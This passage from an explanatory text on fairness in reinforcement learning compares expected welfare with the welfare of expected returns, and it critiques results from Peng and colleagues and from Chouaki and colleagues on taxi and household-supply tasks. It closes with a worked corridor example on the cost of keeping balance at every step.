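| First person gets 2 for certain | 0 | 0 |

Neither column seems right. The first ranks the coin equal to a guaranteed equal split, although the coin always leaves somebody with nothing. The second ranks it equal to giving everything to the first person, although the coin gives the second person a fair chance. The economist Peter Diamond raised the second objection to expected welfare in 1967. Averaging the two columns gives 1, ½ and 0, a ranking most people would probably find more sensible.

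How much the two measures differ depends on the period over which the agent adds up returns. If the coin decides who gets 2 on each of ten days and the returns cover all ten, the welfare of the expected returns is 10 and the expected welfare is about 9.4, because the luck mostly evens out. If each day's returns are counted separately, the expected welfare is 0 every day. Adding up over ten days seems fine for pocket money, but insulin should be counted daily, because a person who goes without it today may not be alive to benefit tomorrow.

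In *Fairness in Cooperative Multi-objective Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning using Expected Utility*, Chouaki, Beynier and colleagues (2026) argue for expected welfare when performance has to be reliable every time, as with power plants that must supply every district of a city each day. Like Roijers and colleagues, they score outcomes by the product and show that the two measures can rank a gamble and a safe option in opposite orders.

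Doubling everyone's share quadruples the product. An even chance of (3, 3) or (0, 0) therefore has an expected product of 4.5, while (2, 2) for certain has a product of 4, so an agent that maximises the expected product will gamble with everyone's share at once. Under the geometric mean, the gamble scores 1.5 and the certain outcome scores 2. If welfare is calculated from expected returns, the product and the geometric mean give the same ranking, because taking a square root after averaging doesn't change the order.

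Peng and colleagues use value iteration to maximise expected welfare, with an augmented state that includes each person's total reward so far, rounded down to a grid. They prove that the result comes within any chosen margin of the best possible if the grid is fine enough and the welfare function has no sudden jumps. The computation required grows exponentially with the number of people. If each person can have 50 different totals, there are 2,500 combinations for two people and more than 300 million for five.

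One test of the method used a simulated taxi that serves between two and five queues of passengers in 100 steps. With two queues, the geometric mean of deliveries was 7.6, compared with 6.4 for the best alternative. With five queues it was 2.3, compared with 1.2. An agent that used a weighted sum scored 0 in both cases because it left at least one queue unserved. The method did less well when the score was the total for the worst-served queue. With two queues it reached 3.0, compared with 4.1 for a simpler method that switches between queues at fixed intervals. An exact optimiser would have scored at least as high as any other method on the measure it optimises, so the coarse grid may have lowered the method's score.

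Nothing in the taxi world happens by chance, so the two measures are equal for any policy that always acts the same way in the same situation. The results are good evidence for keeping track of past rewards, but they don't show how well the method handles chance.

Chouaki and colleagues extend the approach to several agents that act separately. Each agent chooses its actions based on the group's rewards so far and learns from the final product. In one task, three agents could supply nine households of three types. Serving three of each type scores 27 (3 × 3 × 3), and the next best division scores 24 (4 × 3 × 2). The agents averaged about 25, which Chouaki and colleagues take as proof that the agents had learned balanced allocations. An average of 25 shows only that at least a third of episodes were balanced, although the true share was probably higher because the reported scores include discounting,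 which lowers them.

An agent often won't know what the others have achieved, so Chouaki and colleagues let agents exchange their totals when they come within range of each other. In a separate task, this worked less well than full information but better than having no record of past rewards. The method needs a lot of experience and suits only a small number of agents and objectives.

### The cost of balance at every step

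In the resource-balancing experiment with food and drink, Smith and colleagues observed that an agent that sought balance at every step was set back each time it switched, while one that tolerated more imbalance was "fairer across time". This seems to count against fairness to moments, since the more tolerant agent did better.

To see why it might do better, suppose that food for Ann lies at one end of a corridor and food for Ben at the other, and that crossing takes one step in which the agent collects nothing. One agent crosses after every unit. Another collects ten units for Ann, crosses, and collects ten for Ben. After 21 steps, the first has collected 6 for Ann and 5 for Ben, while the second has collected 10 for each. From step 16 on, the worse-off person has more under the second agent than under the first.

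The observation is evidence against insisting on balance between people, or between objectives, at every moment. Fairness to time steps favours the tolerant agent here. If a step's share is whatever the agent collects during it, the empty steps are the worst off. Half of the steps are empty for the agent that keeps crossing, compared with about one in eleven for the tolerant agent. Summing f(x) = 1 − exp(−x) over 220 steps gives 69.5 for the agent that keeps crossing and 126.4 for the tolerant one.

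The tolerant agent makes Ben wait eleven steps for his first unit. In the experiment, food and drink were two needs of a single agent, so no one had to wait while someone else was served. With real people, the length of a fair turn depends on how long each person can wait. If a step is a minute, Ben loses little by waiting and the agent should take the longer turns, but if a step is a day, he may starve before his turn comes.
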